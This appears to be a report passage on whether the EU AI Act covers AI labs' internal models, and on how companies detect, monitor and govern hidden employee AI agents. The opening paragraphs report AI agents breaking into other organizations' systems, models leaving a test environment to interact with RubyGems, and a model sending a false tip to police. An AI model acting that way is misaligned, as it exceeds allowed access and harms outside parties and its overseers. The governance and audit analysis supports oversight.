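European regulators are finding out how far the AI Act reaches inside AI developers. In October 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

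*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The European Commission has said only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

The case for an exemption rests on the Act's wording. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally doesn't cover models used only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights.

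The Commission told Soares that the duties on developers of the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation.

Pistillo argues in detail that the Act covers internal use. The separate exemption for scientific research, Article 2(6), applies only to systems that a company develops and uses solely for that purpose. The Act's preamble treats product-oriented research differently. Under the preamble, a general-purpose model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If putting a system into service includes using it inside the company, the Act covers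 a model that staff use every day, even if no customer can buy it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, likewise reads Article 2(8) as exempting only work before any deployment, internal or external.

The answer may depend on how else the developer was using the model. A model run only in tests fits the wording of the testing exemption well, but the case for the exemption is much weaker if staff were also using the model for their daily work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. That description doesn't settle whether staff used the model for anything besides research. The exemption's wording also wouldn't cover a model already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

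The dispute affects what developers have to report, and therefore any count of agent incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not require reports of future incidents. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that a report from OpenAI is missing for an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. The Commission evidently believes that developers must report at least some test incidents. If a court disagreed, official incident counts could leave out tests that involve tens of thousands of agents.

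The EU's code of practice for AI developers is one way around the dispute. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping those commitments.

### Blocking, approved tools, monitoring and disclosure

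A company that suspects it has hidden agents can block unapproved tools, supply good approved ones, monitor its computers more closely or encourage people to disclose what they use. No published study appears to have measured hidden agent activity before and after any of these policies. The evidence is mostly managers' accounts, vendors' records and one model, and nearly all of it concerns chatbots.

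A technical block works fastest because it can stop uploads to public chatbots from office computers the same day. Canale and Soulis cite Samsung, which banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Among the Australian infrastructure operators, the only one that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early.

The usual objection to blocking is that people will switch to their own devices. One Australian manager said that then "we can't see it at all", and another pointed out that anyone can photograph a screen. The objection is stronger for chatbots than for agents. A chatbot on a phone can summarize a photographed spreadsheet, but an agent on the phone can't edit the original file or run commands on the company's network. Blocking may therefore work better against agents, as long as the company also stops private devices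 from signing in to its email and files.

Bello and Hastings find that prohibition leaves most of the risk in place, but they model a ban without technical blocks, so their finding isn't evidence against such blocks.

Supplying approved tools removes much of employees' reason to hide their AI use, and some of the Australian operators restricted public tools only after providing a replacement. But employees rarely switch completely. In Gartner's survey, 88% of employees with company AI also used personal tools, and at Netskope's customers the number of people with personal accounts probably grew even as they became a smaller share of AI users.

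Approved tools also reduce the hidden share more than the unwatched share. The invented company from the earlier sections has 69,000 hidden actions out of 300,000 a week and leaves 40% of its recorded actions unexamined. If half of the hidden work moves to an approved agent, the hidden share falls from 23% to 11.5%. The unwatched share falls only from 54% to 47%, because 40% of the newly recorded actions also go unexamined.

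Closer monitoring can find agents used by people who ignore both the block and the replacement. The Australian operators monitored AI use more often than they blocked it, partly so that managers could talk to staff about it. But at one operator, software that detects possible leaks of sensitive data produced more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 217 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works in a month. If nobody has time to check the alerts, the activity is recorded but not reviewed.

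In an amnesty, a company promises not to punish employees who declare their agents by a certain date. This can reveal agents on private laptops and home-made scripts that a scanner doesn't recognize, and the employees can explain what they use them for. Canale and Soulis combine scanning with a milder form of openness. When their detector finds an agent, it shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge, rather than blocking the agent. They tested how well the detector finds agents but didn't test whether the notice changes what people do.

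People whose agents break serious rules have the most to lose by coming forward, so employees will probably declare the harmless agents first in an amnesty. A later random audit can estimate what share of agents they declared. If the audit finds 40 agents and employees had declared 10 of them, the amnesty reached about a quarter. If the company then shuts down every declared agent, few people will declare one next year.

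A before-and-after study of any of these policies would need more data than the company's own logs. Suppose 100 employees use personal AI accounts on work computers and another 10 use them only on their phones. After the company blocks the accounts on work computers, the numbers are 20 and 60. The network log shows an 80% fall in users, but the total has fallen only 27%, from 110 to 80. Anonymous surveys before and after the block could detect the move to phones. The company could also start the block in a randomly chosen half of its departments, to separate its effect from the general growth in AI use.

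Based on current evidence, the best order is probably to supply an approved agent, invite people to disclose the agents they use, and then block the remaining routes to important systems, with light monitoring to check the result. Blocking first would leave people with the same work and no permitted tool, and they would hide some of the agents they might otherwise have disclosed.

### Objections to closer monitoring

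Software that searches for agents also collects information about people. A list of programs can reveal that someone uses a chatbot for depression or a tool for writing job applications, even if the employer never reads what they type.

Employment and privacy law limit such searches. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had recorded his private messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts had failed to establish whether the employer had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. The AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. A company can still search for agents under these rules, but it should announce the search, limit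 it to what is necessary and consult staff first.

Some Australian managers feared that heavy-handed controls would seem dictatorial or push AI use onto personal devices. If they are right, stricter monitoring could raise the true hidden share while the measured hidden share falls.

A company can answer part of these objections by recording which tool people use, but not what they write. Canale and Soulis designed their detector never to read the content of people's work. The code is public, so a works council could ask an expert to check this. The company can also delete names after a month and keep only the counts.

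Such a detector can show that an agent ran on a payroll manager's laptop but not whether it sent anyone's salary to an outside service, so it can't replace review of what agents do. A reasonable compromise is to read content logs only from approved agents on company accounts, after telling staff that someone may read them.

### What an inventory can support

A company that makes a claim about its agents should also state what share of their actions it examined. The invented company examined 138,600 of roughly 300,000 actions a week, or about 46%. If it found no violations of its data rules among those actions, it should report that result with the 46% figure and add that an estimated 13–37% of all actions came from agents it had no record of.

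Some claims concern a rate, for example that no more than 0.3% of agent actions break the data rules. Let *L* be that limit, *v* the share of recorded actions that break the rules, *h* the hidden share, and *r* how many times likelier a hidden action is to break them. The claim is true if:

*v*(1 − *h*) + *rvh* ≤ *L*

When *r* is greater than 1, this gives a maximum for the hidden share:

*h* ≤ (*L* − *v*) / (*v*(*r* − 1))

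If *v* is 0.2% and *r* is 3, the maximum is 25%. The company's central estimate of 23% is below that, but its range extends to 37%, so the company shouldn't make the claim. If *r* could be as high as 5, the maximum drops to 12.5%, which is below the company's entire range.

Other claims allow no exceptions. When the AI Act's rules take effect, a company will need human oversight of every high-risk agent that screens job applicants, and one hidden agent will break the rule. A random audit is little help with such claims. If an auditor examines 300 of the company's 5,000 computers and finds no such agent, up to 1% of the computers, or about 50, could still have one. Checking all 20 computers in the recruitment department would cost much less and come closer to showing whether the company complies.

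The same approach works for payments, customer records and industrial controls. An auditor can list every account that can make changes in the system, then ask each account's owner whether any software uses it. Even a hidden agent on a machine that no scan covers has to use one of those accounts, unless it breaks in.

Some protections work without anyone finding the agent. Removing privileges that an employee doesn't need also limits any coding agent the employee starts. For payments, a company could require a second person's approval above $5,000 and cap what each account can send without approval at $20,000 a day. The daily cap prevents an agent from sending unlimited payments of $4,999, and it applies whether 5% or 50% of agent activity is hidden. Such limits also slow down people who use no agents, so they make most sense where a mistake is expensive or hard to undo.

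### When better measurement costs more than it is worth

A better estimate is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose incidents involving recorded agents cost the company $200,000 a year, and a monitoring product that costs $60,000 a year would prevent half of the losses from hidden agents.

If hidden actions are as risky as recorded ones, a hidden share of 13–37% means that hidden agents cause losses of $30,000 to $117,000 a year. Preventing half of those losses would save at most $59,000, so the company shouldn't buy the product even if the true share is 37%. A more precise estimate within this range wouldn't change the decision.

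If hidden actions are three times as risky, the product pays for itself when the hidden share is above about 17%. At the central estimate of 23%, it saves about $90,000 a year, so the company should buy it. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the true share is below 17%, and that buying the product would then lose the company an average of $10,000 a year. Even a perfect measurement would save only about $1,500 a year (15% of $10,000). An audit of 300 computers takes about 600 hours and would cost far more than that.

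In this example, the decision depends more on the relative risk than on the hidden share. The company would learn more by reading samples of what its hidden agents did than by counting the agents again.

A more precise count is worth paying for when the estimated range crosses a threshold and a wrong decision would be expensive. Suppose a $2 million contract depends on the claim about data rules, and the maximum hidden share is 25%. With a range of 13–37%, the company can't make the claim. A $40,000 audit that could bring the top of the range below 25% might then be well worth the cost.
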